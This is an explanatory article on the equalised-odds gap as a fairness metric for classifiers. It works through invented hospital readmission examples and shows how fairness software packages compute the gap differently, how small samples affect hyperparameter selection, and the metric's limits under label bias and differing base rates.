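# The equalised-odds gap as a fairness metric, and its use in choosing hyperparameters by nested cross-validation

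## What does it mean for a classifier to make different errors for different groups?

The equalised-odds gap measures how far a classifier's error rates differ between groups of people, such as women and men or patients of different races. A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past records, that sorts cases into classes, such as loans that will or won't default, or scans with or without a tumour. Researchers report the gap as evidence of how fair a classifier is, and some also use it during development to choose among many candidate versions. The arithmetic is simple in both uses, and most of the difficulty comes from counting errors among small numbers of people.

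Hospital readmission is a useful example because hospitals routinely make this kind of prediction and it is easy to see who is harmed by a mistake. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive models inside their electronic health records in 2024, most often to predict the course or risks of inpatients. Among the hospitals with such models, 74% had evaluated at least some of them for bias. A hospital that knows who is likely to come back within 30 days can plan those patients' discharge more carefully or arrange follow-up care. It also has a financial reason to prevent readmissions, because the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services have penalised hospitals with excessive readmission rates since 2012 (Wang, Weiner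 and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*).

### Scores, thresholds and labels

A binary classifier labels each person positive or negative. Most classifiers do this in two steps. A model first gives each person a score, often an estimate of the probability that the outcome will occur. The classifier then labels everyone who scores above a cut-off, called the decision threshold, as positive and everyone else as negative.

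Choosing the threshold is a separate decision from computing the score. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, defaults to a probability of 0.5, and its *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* explains why that is often a poor choice. A doctor looking for tumours would rather order some unnecessary tests than miss a cancer, so a threshold well below 0.5 may be better. Lowering the threshold catches more of the true cases but also raises more false alarms. This trade-off is avoidable only if the score separates the two classes perfectly.

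The "positive" class is the outcome that the model is meant to predict, which may be good or bad for the person. The textbook chapter *Classification* contrasts hiring, where a false negative is a lost opportunity, with loan default, where the positive class is undesirable and a false positive is the lost opportunity. In hospital readmission, the outcome is bad for the patient, but a patient who is likely to be readmitted has good reason to want the positive label because it brings extra care.

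### Two confusion matrices

In this invented example, a hospital predicts readmission for 1,000 patients, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. The characteristic that separates the groups, which could be sex, race or income, is the *sensitive attribute*. Within 30 days, 240 patients in group A and 40 in group B return. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members whose true label is positive, which is 0.30 in A and 0.20 in B.

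Once the 30 days are over, the hospital can compare each label with what happened. A patient who got a positive label and returned is a true positive, and one who got a positive label and stayed well is a false positive. A patient who got a negative label and returned is a false negative: the hospital missed this person. The remaining patients, with a negative label and no return, are true negatives. A *confusion matrix* is the table of these four counts. For one classifier, the two groups' matrices look like this:

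| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A: returned** | 192 true positives | 48 false negatives | 240 |
| **Group A: did not return** | 112 false positives | 448 true negatives | 560 |
| **Group B: returned** | 28 true positives | 12 false negatives | 40 |
| **Group B: did not return** | 32 false positives | 128 true negatives | 160 |

Two rates summarise each matrix. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive, and medical papers usually call it sensitivity. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels positive. In symbols,

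TPR = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

In group A the TPR is 192/240 = 0.80, and in group B it is 28/40 = 0.70. The FPR is 0.20 in both groups (112/560 in A and 32/160 in B).

So a patient who would have stayed well is equally likely to get a false alarm in either group. But among patients who will return, the classifier misses 20% in group A and 30% in group B. This share is the false negative rate, which equals 1 minus the TPR, and much of the medical literature reports it in place of the TPR. Group A still has more missed patients, 48 compared with 12 in group B, because six times as many of its patients return.

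Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, nearly hides the problem. It is 0.80 in group A (640 of 800) and 0.78 in group B (156 of 200). A difference of ten percentage points among the patients who most need attention shrinks to two points overall because four-fifths of group B did not return, and the classifier is as accurate for those patients as for their counterparts in group A.

*Demographic parity* compares groups without looking at errors. It requires a classifier to give positive labels at the same rate in every group. The classifier in the example fails this requirement, since it gives positive labels to 304 of 800 patients in A (38%) and 60 of 200 in B (30%). But a perfect classifier would fail it too, because it would label exactly the 30% of A and the 20% of B who return. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) made this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*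 and proposed equalised odds, a criterion that a perfect classifier always meets. Equalised odds requires the same TPR and the same FPR in every group, and the equalised-odds gap is a single number that measures how far a classifier falls short of this.

### Error rates in real readmission models

The differences in the invented hospital are of a realistic size. Wang and colleagues applied several established readmission models to 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. One model, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, had more than 100 variables. In Florida, with its published coefficients, this model had a TPR of 0.53 for White patients and 0.72 for Black patients. Its FPR was 0.34 for White patients and 0.47 for Black patients.

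Both rates are higher for Black patients, as happens when a model gives one group generally higher scores. The recorded miss rate was therefore higher for White patients, and the recorded false-alarm rate was higher for Black patients. Wang and colleagues were cautious about this result because Black patients in the data had more chronic illness and longer stays, and some of the false alarms may have been people who needed to come back but put it off or could not get care. A confusion matrix would still count these patients as false alarms, because it compares the predicted label only with what the records show.

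The researchers also retrained the same model on half of the relevant Florida discharges and tested it on the rest. The TPR rose to 0.59 for White patients and stayed at 0.72 for Black patients, while the FPRs fell to 0.30 and 0.38. Both differences narrowed, although the task and the list of variables were the same.

The type of algorithm can matter as well. Ahmed (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models and its impact on patient safety*, reviews a comparison of four algorithms that predicted readmission for 112,077 patients after surgery for colorectal cancer. All four had significantly different error rates across racial groups, but the disparities were smallest for a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. Ahmed notes that when the false negative rate is higher in one group, at-risk patients in that group may not get help in time. If the size of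 the difference depends on how a developer builds the model, it makes sense to consider that difference when choosing one.

### How developers choose a model

During training, an algorithm sets a model's *parameters*, such as the weight that a formula gives to a patient's age. Other settings come from outside the algorithm. scikit-learn's *Tuning the hyper-parameters of an estimator* defines these *hyperparameters* as parameters that an algorithm does not learn directly during training. One example is the strength of the penalty that keeps a model simple. A *configuration* is one complete set of hyperparameter values. Developers usually try many configurations and compare the results, because they don't know in advance which will work best.

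A fair comparison needs data that were not used to train the model. A model that memorised its training examples would score perfectly on them but could still be useless for the next patient. This failure is called overfitting. Developers therefore hold some data back. But if they try fifty configurations on the same held-back data and keep the best, they have fitted their choice to that data, and the winner's score is no longer a reliable estimate of how it will perform on new data. Developers therefore usually divide the data in three. They use the *training* data to set the parameters, the *validation* data to choose between configurations, and the *test* data only at the end.

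Three-way splits are expensive when data are scarce, and the winner may depend on which patients happened to land in the validation set. *K-fold cross-validation* reduces both problems. As scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* describes the procedure, the developer still sets a test set aside, then divides the remaining data into k parts of roughly equal size, the folds. For each configuration, the steps are:

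1. Train a model on all the folds except one.
2. Measure its performance on the fold left out.
3. Repeat until every fold has had its turn as the validation data.
4. Average the k results.

Every patient's data is used for both training and validation, but never for both in the same round. The procedure selects the configuration with the best average score across rounds. Nested cross-validation repeats this whole selection inside an outer loop, so that the test data rotate too.

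Instead of accuracy, this procedure could use a difference in error rates, alone or combined with another measure. *Fair prediction of hospital readmission*, a worked example from tidymodels, a set of modelling packages for the language R, does this with records of 71,515 hospital stays by patients with diabetes. It compares 42 configurations by ten-fold cross-validation. The ten whose scores best separate patients who return from patients who don't are almost level. They range from 0.600 to 0.605 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with standard errors of about 0.004. The example then chooses a configuration from one family of models by combining this measure with an equalised-odds measure across racial groups. When candidates are that close on predictive performance, the fairness measure can easily determine which one is chosen.

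### Few people in each fold

Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside when they defined equalised odds. Two groups with four cells each give eight quantities, and they reasoned that a sample can estimate these very accurately when the groups and outcomes are "reasonably well balanced", so they treated the true rates as known. This simplification is sensible in a paper about what fairness should mean, but someone choosing between configurations has to estimate the rates from a sample.

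In the invented hospital, the classifier caught 28 of group B's 40 returning patients. Had it caught four more, the TPR would have been 0.80 in both groups. If we divide the 1,000 patients into five folds of 200, ignoring the separate test set for simplicity, an average fold contains 48 returning patients from group A and 8 from group B. One extra miss among those 8 lowers group B's TPR by 12.5 percentage points, which is more than the ten-point difference the hospital is trying to measure. One extra miss in group A lowers its TPR by about two points.

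The hospital also cannot count on getting 8 returning patients from group B in a fold. A common precaution is to stratify the folds, which keeps the share of positives about the same in each one. However, the standard stratified splitter in scikit-learn balances only the outcome, not the sensitive attribute, so the number from group B will often be two or three higher or lower.

Real data have the same weakness, even in large collections. The tidymodels example divides its hospital stays at random into ten parts and computes the readmission rate for each racial group in each part. Among the 53,491 stays in the "Caucasian" category, the rate varied between parts with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Among the 497 stays in the "Asian" category, the standard deviation was 3 points, around an average rate of about 8%. Only about 41 of those 497 stays led to a readmission, so a tenth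 of the data would contain about four readmissions from which to estimate a TPR. The example then merges the smaller categories into one, which makes the estimates steadier but makes it impossible to see how the model treats each category.

A large measured difference between groups can be weak evidence of a real one. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model's sensitivity was 0.83 for white patients and 0.57 for Black patients, a difference more than twice as large as the one in the invented hospital. But the 95% confidence interval for Black patients ran from 0.33 to 0.81, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = .07). *P-WIN deployment* concludes that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups", but an interval that wide is compatible both with near-equality and with a model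 that misses two-thirds of the emergencies among Black children.

A reader of a published result can see the confidence interval and give the estimate less weight if the interval is wide. An automatic search doesn't account for this uncertainty unless someone programs it to. It computes the difference in error rates for each configuration on each fold, averages across folds, and keeps the configuration with the smallest average. The choice of model can therefore depend on differences estimated from very few people.

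## How is the equalised-odds gap calculated, and why do software packages disagree?

An automatic search needs a single number to minimise, but equalised odds compares two rates, the TPR and the FPR. Software packages combine the differences in these rates in different ways, often under the same name, and the choice of method can change which model looks fairest.

### Two exact criteria

Hardt and colleagues stated equalised odds in terms of probability. Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the label that the classifier gives, and G the person's group. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if Ŷ is independent of G conditional on Y. For the hospital, this means that once we know whether a patient returned, the patient's group tells us nothing more about which label the patient got. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the condition comes down to two equations:

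Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The vertical bar means "given that". The equation with Y = 1 requires equal TPRs, and the equation with Y = 0 requires equal FPRs.

*Equal opportunity* is a weaker criterion that keeps only the equation for Y = 1. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. The criterion then requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in both groups, but it requires nothing for people who would default.

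Equal opportunity therefore depends on which outcome the developer codes as positive. The invented classifier has a TPR of 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B, so it fails when "returned" is the positive class. If "stayed well" were the positive class, the TPR would be the share of well patients whom the classifier correctly identifies. That share is 0.80 in both groups, so the same predictions would pass. Recoding doesn't affect equalised odds, because it only swaps the two equations.

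The definition also applies to scores. If a score is independent of the group given the true label, every threshold on it produces a classifier that satisfies equalised odds. Otherwise, the groups' error rates may be closer at one threshold than at another, so the gap depends on the threshold as well as the model.

### From a criterion to a number

In practice, a classifier almost never meets these equations exactly. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* that even a fair model's rates are rarely identical across groups, so it is more useful to measure how far apart the rates are. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the guide to the open-source Python package Fairlearn, separates parity constraints, which are the exact criteria, from disparity metrics, which measure the departure from them. The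 equalised-odds gap is a disparity metric.

Hardt and colleagues represent each group as a point on a graph, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. Equalised odds holds when the points coincide, while equal opportunity requires only that they be at the same height. A gap is a kind of distance between the points, which can be measured in more than one way.

Write ΔTPR for group B's TPR minus group A's, and ΔFPR for the same difference in FPRs. Three formulas are common:

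- larger gap = max(|ΔTPR|, |ΔFPR|)
- mean absolute gap = (|ΔTPR| + |ΔFPR|) / 2
- signed average = (ΔTPR + ΔFPR) / 2

Suppose the hospital has three candidate models. Model P is the classifier from the confusion matrices above. The rates for model Q are rounded to two decimals.

| Model | TPR in A | TPR in B | FPR in A | FPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
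| S | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Candidate P has a TPR gap of 0.10 and an FPR gap of 0, while candidate Q has a gap of 0.07 in both rates. The larger of the two gaps is 0.10 for P and 0.07 for Q, so a search that minimises it chooses Q. The mean absolute gap is 0.05 for P and 0.07 for Q, so a search that minimises the mean chooses P.

Both answers are valid. The maximum depends only on the rate with the larger gap, while in the mean a small gap in one rate can offset a large gap in the other. A hospital that mainly worries about missed patients might prefer Q, which has the smaller TPR gap, but the equal-opportunity gap would show this more directly.

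The mean absolute gap lies between half the larger gap and the whole of it, so a published mean of 0.05 could reflect a larger gap of 0.05 to 0.10. The choice of formula also affects which models meet a fixed limit. The R package mlr3fairness, documented in *Fairness Measures*, includes a measure that scores accuracy subject to an equalised-odds value below 0.05. The package computes that value as a mean, so a model with a TPR gap of 0.09 and equal FPRs would pass, but it would fail if the same limit applied to the larger gap.

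### Averages that cancel

A more serious problem with the signed average is that it can give a perfect score to a model that treats one group worse on both kinds of error. Model S misses more of the returning patients in group B than in group A and also raises more false alarms in group B, but its differences of −0.10 in the TPR and +0.10 in the FPR average to zero.

AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit that originated at IBM, calculates this signed average in its function `average_odds_difference`. Its documentation states that a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds", which is wrong for model S. In April 2024, a user complained in AIF360's issue tracker that the toolkit misrepresents the metric as a relaxation of equalised odds. A separate function, `average_odds_error`, takes absolute values before averaging, so the statement is correct for that function.

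The signed average equals the difference between the groups in (TPR + FPR)/2, which is the share of a group that would get a positive label if exactly half its members were actual positives. It therefore compares how often a classifier gives positive labels, much as demographic parity does, but with the base rates made equal. For S, this share is 0.50 in both groups.

Other packages reverse one of the signs. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, which documents the company's fairness library Jurity, gives this formula for "average odds":

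[(FPR in group 1 − FPR in group 2) + (TPR in group 2 − TPR in group 1)] / 2

This is the difference in balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of actual negatives that a classifier labels correctly). With group B as group 1, the formula gives 0.10 for S but zero for Q, because Q's TPR and FPR are both lower in group B and the two differences cancel. Similarly, the readmission model that Wang and colleagues tested in Florida with its published coefficients has a lower TPR and FPR for White patients. Its larger gap is 0.19 and its mean absolute gap is 0.16, but the formula with the reversed sign gives an absolute value of only 0.03.

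Documentation can leave a reader unsure which signs apply. IBM's *Average odds difference metric* (2025) describes a difference in false positive and false negative rates, but its formulas use the false positive and true positive rates. This changes a signed average, so model S scores 0 with the true positive rate and 0.10 with the false negative rate. The page also gives the range as 0 to 1, but explains what a negative value means. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* (2025) mixes the same terms, but this doesn't affect the result because the absolute difference between two groups' false negative rates equals the absolute difference between their true positive rates.

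A signed average can also mislead people who know that the ideal value is zero. According to Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff*, values between −0.1 and 0.1 are acceptable, but a model with a TPR difference of −0.50 and an FPR difference of +0.50 would score 0 because the two cancel. A hyperparameter search that minimises the signed average would also favour large negative values. Taking the absolute value of the average would prevent this, but the two differences could still cancel.

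Fairlearn's developers faced this choice when a contributor proposed adding an average-odds function. In the discussion under *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, one reviewer noticed that AIF360's differences could cancel each other out, and another was surprised that the toolkit allowed this. The developers kept the larger gap as the default and decided to offer the mean of the absolute gaps as an option. One participant disliked the mean because a very good result on one rate could offset a very bad result on the other, and advised people to report the two rates separately.

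### Ratios

A difference of one percentage point may be small or large depending on the rates. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a recidivism model with an FPR of 0.02 for Black people and 0.01 for White people. The difference is 0.01, but the model is twice as likely to wrongly flag a Black person as a White person. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.5, which shows this disparity more clearly.

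Fairlearn also offers a ratio. For each of the two rates, it divides the smallest group value by the largest, and by default it returns the smaller of the two ratios. A ratio of 1 means parity, so a search has to maximise it. Model P has a TPR ratio of 0.70/0.80, or 0.88, and an FPR ratio of 1, so its score is 0.88. Model Q's FPR is about 0.131 in group B and 0.200 in group A, which gives it a score of 0.66. Model S scores 0.67. Q is therefore the worst of the three by this ratio, although it is the best when models are compared by the larger of their TPR and FPR gaps.

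Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They argue from the definition of unfairness by ratio as 1 minus the smaller rate over the larger, which equals the absolute difference divided by the larger rate. Since rates never exceed 1, unfairness by ratio is always at least as large as the difference. A limit on the ratio therefore also limits the difference, while a small difference leaves the ratio almost unrestricted. They also asked five teams that had published conference papers why they had trained models with one of the two methods. All five had used the difference only because earlier work did.

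The argument is strongest for rare errors with serious consequences, but a ratio depends on whether one counts successes or failures. In model P, the TPRs of 0.80 and 0.70 have a ratio of 0.88. The corresponding false negative rates, 0.20 and 0.30, have a ratio of 0.67. The difference is 0.10 either way. Someone who chooses a ratio must therefore also decide which of these rates to apply it to. Ratios also become unstable when rates are close to zero, and they need a special rule when both rates are exactly zero.

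### Three or more groups

Two groups give only one pair to compare, but with more groups the usual approach is to take the range, which is the highest rate minus the lowest. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) writes the equalised-odds gap as a maximum over all pairs of groups and both true labels, which equals the larger of the TPR range and the FPR range.

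Fairlearn can instead measure how far each group's rate is from the overall rate and return the largest distance. This is a natural alternative because, as Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* shows, equalised odds holds exactly when every group's TPR and FPR match the overall rates. Both methods give zero in the same cases, but otherwise the largest distance from the overall rate can be as little as half the range. The choice matters even with two groups. Model P catches 220 of all 280 returning patients, an overall TPR of 0.786. Group B's TPR is 0.086 below that, so the result is 0.086 instead of the default method's 0.10. Group A's TPR is only 0.014 above the overall rate, because most of the returning patients are in group A.

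The same guide contains a small example with 18 people in three groups. The TPRs are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, and the FPRs are 1.00, 0 and 0.67. For the same predictions, Fairlearn's default gives a gap of 1.0, the worst possible value, while the mean of the two ranges is 0.60 and the largest distance to an overall rate is 0.67. Averaging the largest TPR distance and the largest FPR distance gives 0.38. The FPR of 0 comes from a group with only one actual negative. If the classifier had labelled that person positive, the default gap would have been 0.33.

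The gap also depends on how patients are divided into groups. Suppose group A's 240 returning patients are split into two groups of 120, with TPRs of 0.90 and 0.70. Their combined TPR is still 0.80, but the range across the three groups is 0.20 instead of 0.10. Splitting a group cannot reduce the range, because the group's overall rate always lies between the rates of its parts. Two studies can therefore apply the same formula to the same patients and get different gaps because one merged its smaller categories.

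A range also doesn't show which groups are at the extremes, and these may change from one configuration to the next. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) avoids this by fixing the pair of groups in advance for its ratios of positive-label rates, for example by dividing the rate for the lowest income quartile by the rate for the highest. Each ratio then shows which of the two groups has the higher rate, but it provides no information about the other groups.

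### One name for several measures

yardstick, the tidymodels package for measuring performance, uses the larger gap. It compares sensitivity and specificity across groups, and since specificity is 1 minus the FPR, its result should match Fairlearn's default. The source code, yardstick's *R/fair-equalized_odds.R*, calculates a range for each measure and then takes the maximum. However, the documentation also includes an example of a custom version that takes one range over all the sensitivities and specificities together. If a classifier had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 in every group, its equalised-odds gap would be zero, but the custom version would return 0.10.

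The R package `fairness` differs more. *Tutorial to the fairness R package* (Varga and Kozodoi, 2025) describes an equalised-odds function that uses only the TPR and reports each group's value relative to a chosen base group. The FPR has a separate function. The help page for the equalised-odds function, *Equalized Odds*, lists "Equal Opportunity" as another name for the same metric. In an example from Kozodoi and Varga (2020), the TPR is 0.4720 for the base group, "Caucasian", and 0.7526 for "African_American". The output for "African_American" is 1.5943, which can't be an equalised-odds gap because that gap never exceeds 1. It is the ratio of the two TPRs, whose difference is 0.28.

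The table applies these conventions to the hospital's three models. Group B is the unprivileged group, or group 1, in the signed results, and group A is the base in the `fairness` result.

| Software | What it calculates | P | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn difference, yardstick | larger gap | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| mlr3fairness, AIF360 `average_odds_error` | mean absolute gap | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
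| AIF360 `average_odds_difference` | signed average | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Fidelity "average odds" | signed average, TPR reversed | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Fairlearn ratio | smaller of the TPR and FPR ratios | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| R package `fairness` | ratio of TPRs | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

P and S are indistinguishable in the last row, although S raises 50% more false alarms among group B's well patients.

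Research papers also disagree on the formula. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the abbreviation EOD for the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. *BiasGuard* (2025) uses it for the mean of the two absolute gaps, and *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) defines "Equalized Odds Difference" as the TPR range alone. For a model with equal TPRs and an FPR gap of 0.10, the three formulas give 0.10, 0.05 and 0.

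The definition also varies in work on choosing models. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) searched over hyperparameters with an averaged version of equalised odds. A search that used the larger gap could have chosen a different model from the same candidates, as with P and Q. Even naming the software may not make clear which version was used. The mlr3fairness help page *Composite Fairness Measure* shows the mean as the default way to combine measures, but its description of that argument gives the default as the sum, which would double every value.

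### What to report

One sentence can prevent much of this confusion. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images of the retina, defines its gap as the maximum of the TPR and FPR gaps and adds that it is "not the average". A reproducible result also needs a few other details:

- the positive class and the decision threshold
- the groups, including any that the researchers merged or left out
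- whether the comparison is a difference or a ratio, and whether it keeps its sign
- for three or more groups, whether it uses the range, the distance to the overall rate or a fixed reference group
- what happens when a group has no actual positives or no actual negatives, so that one of its rates does not exist
- for cross-validation, whether the result is a fold-averaged gap or a pooled gap
- the software version and any options that differ from the defaults

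Publishing the rates themselves helps even more. The R function in *eval_eq_odds* reports the false negative rate and the FPR for each of two groups, along with their differences, ratios and confidence regions. The four counts in each group's confusion matrix (eight numbers in total for model P) are better still, because readers can use them to calculate every version of the gap and see how many people each rate depends on.

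## What does a small gap show about fairness, and what does it miss?

A small equalised-odds gap means that a classifier's recorded error rates are similar across groups, but the classifier can still be unfair or useless.

### The case for equal error rates

A perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds, though it can violate demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues add that equalised odds becomes easier to satisfy as a classifier becomes more accurate. More accurate classifiers therefore often have smaller gaps.

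Equalised odds also lets a classifier give positive labels at different rates in different groups. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, worked out how far the rates can differ. If the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, then

difference in positive-label rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

Suppose the hospital had a model E with a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups. It would label 36.5% of group A and 31% of group B positive, a difference of 5.5 percentage points, which is just over half the ten-point difference in base rates. The positive-label rates would be equal only if the base rates were equal or the TPR equalled the FPR. In the second case, the labels would carry no information about who returns. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the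 same conclusion by a graphical method.

The check also needs only each person's predicted label, outcome and group, so an outsider can test a credit score whose formula is secret. However, Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with identical scores, outcomes and groups. In one, the best score uses group membership directly, which looks like profiling. In the other, it uses only a feature such as income, which predicts repayment and differs between the groups. The gap is the same in both, so you can't tell from the gap what caused it.

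Equalised odds also shifts some of the burden of poor prediction from borrowers to the lender. Hardt and colleagues calculated a lender's profit from 301,536 credit scores collected in 2003. With one threshold for everyone, the lender made 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white ones. Under equalised odds, profit fell to 80.2% of the maximum, because the scores were less accurate for minority groups and the lender could no longer benefit from their greater accuracy for white borrowers. A lender can respond by collecting better data, which borrowers cannot do. Lending also became more cautious, and people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

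### When the true positive rate is enough

This lender lost much less profit under equal opportunity, keeping 92.8% of the maximum. The criterion suits decisions in which missing an actual positive does most of the harm. A hospital that misses a returning patient may lose the chance to prevent an emergency, while a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary appointment. The staff could reasonably compare TPRs and accept some difference in FPRs.

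Detention before trial is different because, if the positive label means "likely to reoffend", a false positive can keep someone in jail who would have committed no crime. The equal-opportunity gap does not measure these errors, so the comparison has to include the FPR.

### When the records are wrong

Errors in the records, like those that Wang and colleagues suspected in Florida, can distort the gap in either direction. Model P's gap of 0.10 comes from recorded TPRs of 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B. Suppose group A's records are correct, but 10 of the 160 patients in group B recorded as "stayed well" needed to return and couldn't get care. If the model flagged 2 of these 10, its true TPR in group B is 30/50, or 0.60, and the gap is 0.20. If it flagged 8, the true TPR is 36/50, or 0.72, and the gap is 0.08. The hospital can't tell from its records which is the case.

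*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) raised the same problem about predicting crime. In the latest figures at the time, US police had solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people whose records show no new offence may have committed one. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, the measured error rates will be misleading.

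*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes models trained on data in which some of the disadvantaged group's positive examples were wrongly labelled negative. These errors affected fairness considerably more than a shortage of training examples from that group did, and they particularly changed the group's true positive rate.

When labels are wrong, the measured gap between groups can shrink while the real one grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment with models that outline parts of an image, scored by how well their outlines overlap with the labelled ones. On photographs of faces, raising label corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the gap measured against the corrupted labels from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the gap measured against the correct labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points. These gaps are in overlap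 rather than equalised odds, but both metrics depend on the labels in the same way.

Defenders of equalised odds can reply that accuracy depends on the labels too, so the remedy is to choose a better outcome to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, mention predicting arrests for violent offences instead of minor ones, because differences in policing probably distort them less. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) distinguishes factual labels, such as an income above $50,000, from judgements, such as whether a bank's client is a "good risk". If prejudice influenced the judgements, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds will reproduce the biased base rates. Readmission falls between the two, because a return to hospital is a fact, but hospitals are often interested in it as a sign that someone needed care.

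Biased labels make the equalised-odds gap equally unreliable whether it is published or used for selection, but in selection they can also lead to choosing the wrong model. *ABCFair* (2024) compared methods on data that included a school dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. The methods with the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

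### What a positive label means in each group

Even with perfect records, equal error rates don't make a positive label equally reliable in every group. Model E has a gap of zero. In group A, it correctly flags 180 of the 240 returning patients and wrongly flags 112 of the 560 who stay well, so 180 of its 292 positive labels are right, or about 62%. In group B, it flags 30 of the 40 returning patients and 32 of the 160 who stay well, so 30 of its 62 positive labels are right, or about 48%.

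This share is the *positive predictive value* (PPV). It is lower in group B because fewer patients in that group return for each one who stays well. A nurse working through the list would find that most group B alerts were false alarms, and might start to take them less seriously.

Chouldechova expressed the conflict in one equation, in which p is a group's base rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

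If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives. To give model E a PPV of 62% in group B while keeping its TPR at 0.75, the hospital would have to reduce the FPR there from 0.20 to about 0.12. That would create an equalised-odds gap of 0.08.

The equation explains a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' base rates were so different. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants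 and 39% for white defendants.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It requires calibration within each group, so that about 40% of the people in each group with a score of 0.4 are actual positives. It also requires the average score among actual positives to be the same in each group, and likewise among actual negatives. A score can meet all these conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and it can nearly meet them only if one of those situations nearly holds.

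A hospital can keep calibrated scores and still make decisions with equal error rates, for example by using a different threshold for each group. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) call it a misconception that calibration rules out equal error rates, because the theorem applies both requirements to the same output. But the positive labels would still have unequal predictive values, so the nurse's problem would remain.

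Chouldechova thought accepting unequal PPVs might be best in at least some cases. Keeping them equal while matching the two groups' FPRs would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. The choice depends on whether it matters more that people with the same outcome face the same chance of error, or that a positive label is equally likely to be correct in both groups. Researchers can report the PPVs beside the gap and let readers judge, but if they choose hyperparameters by minimising the gap, they have already put equal error rates ahead of equal PPVs.

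### Different distributions of risk

A gap can also appear when every risk estimate is correct and everyone faces the same threshold. Suppose the hospital sorts its patients into two levels of risk, and 60% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk patients return. It flags only the high-risk patients.

| | High risk | Low risk | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 320 patients, 192 return | 480 patients, 48 return | 0.80 | 0.23 |
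| **Group B** | 40 patients, 24 return | 160 patients, 16 return | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The gap is 0.20, even though two patients with the same risk always get the same label. It arises because a larger share of group B's returning patients come from the low-risk level. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Whether a rule holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people near the threshold, but error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below it.

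Their example used the Broward County data, in which police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They supposed that the best policy was to detain everyone with a risk above 25%. The best way to equalise false positive rates would then be to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. White defendants with risks between those thresholds would be jailed, while Black defendants with the same risks would go free. If most victims live in the same community as the offender, Black communities would also suffer more crime.

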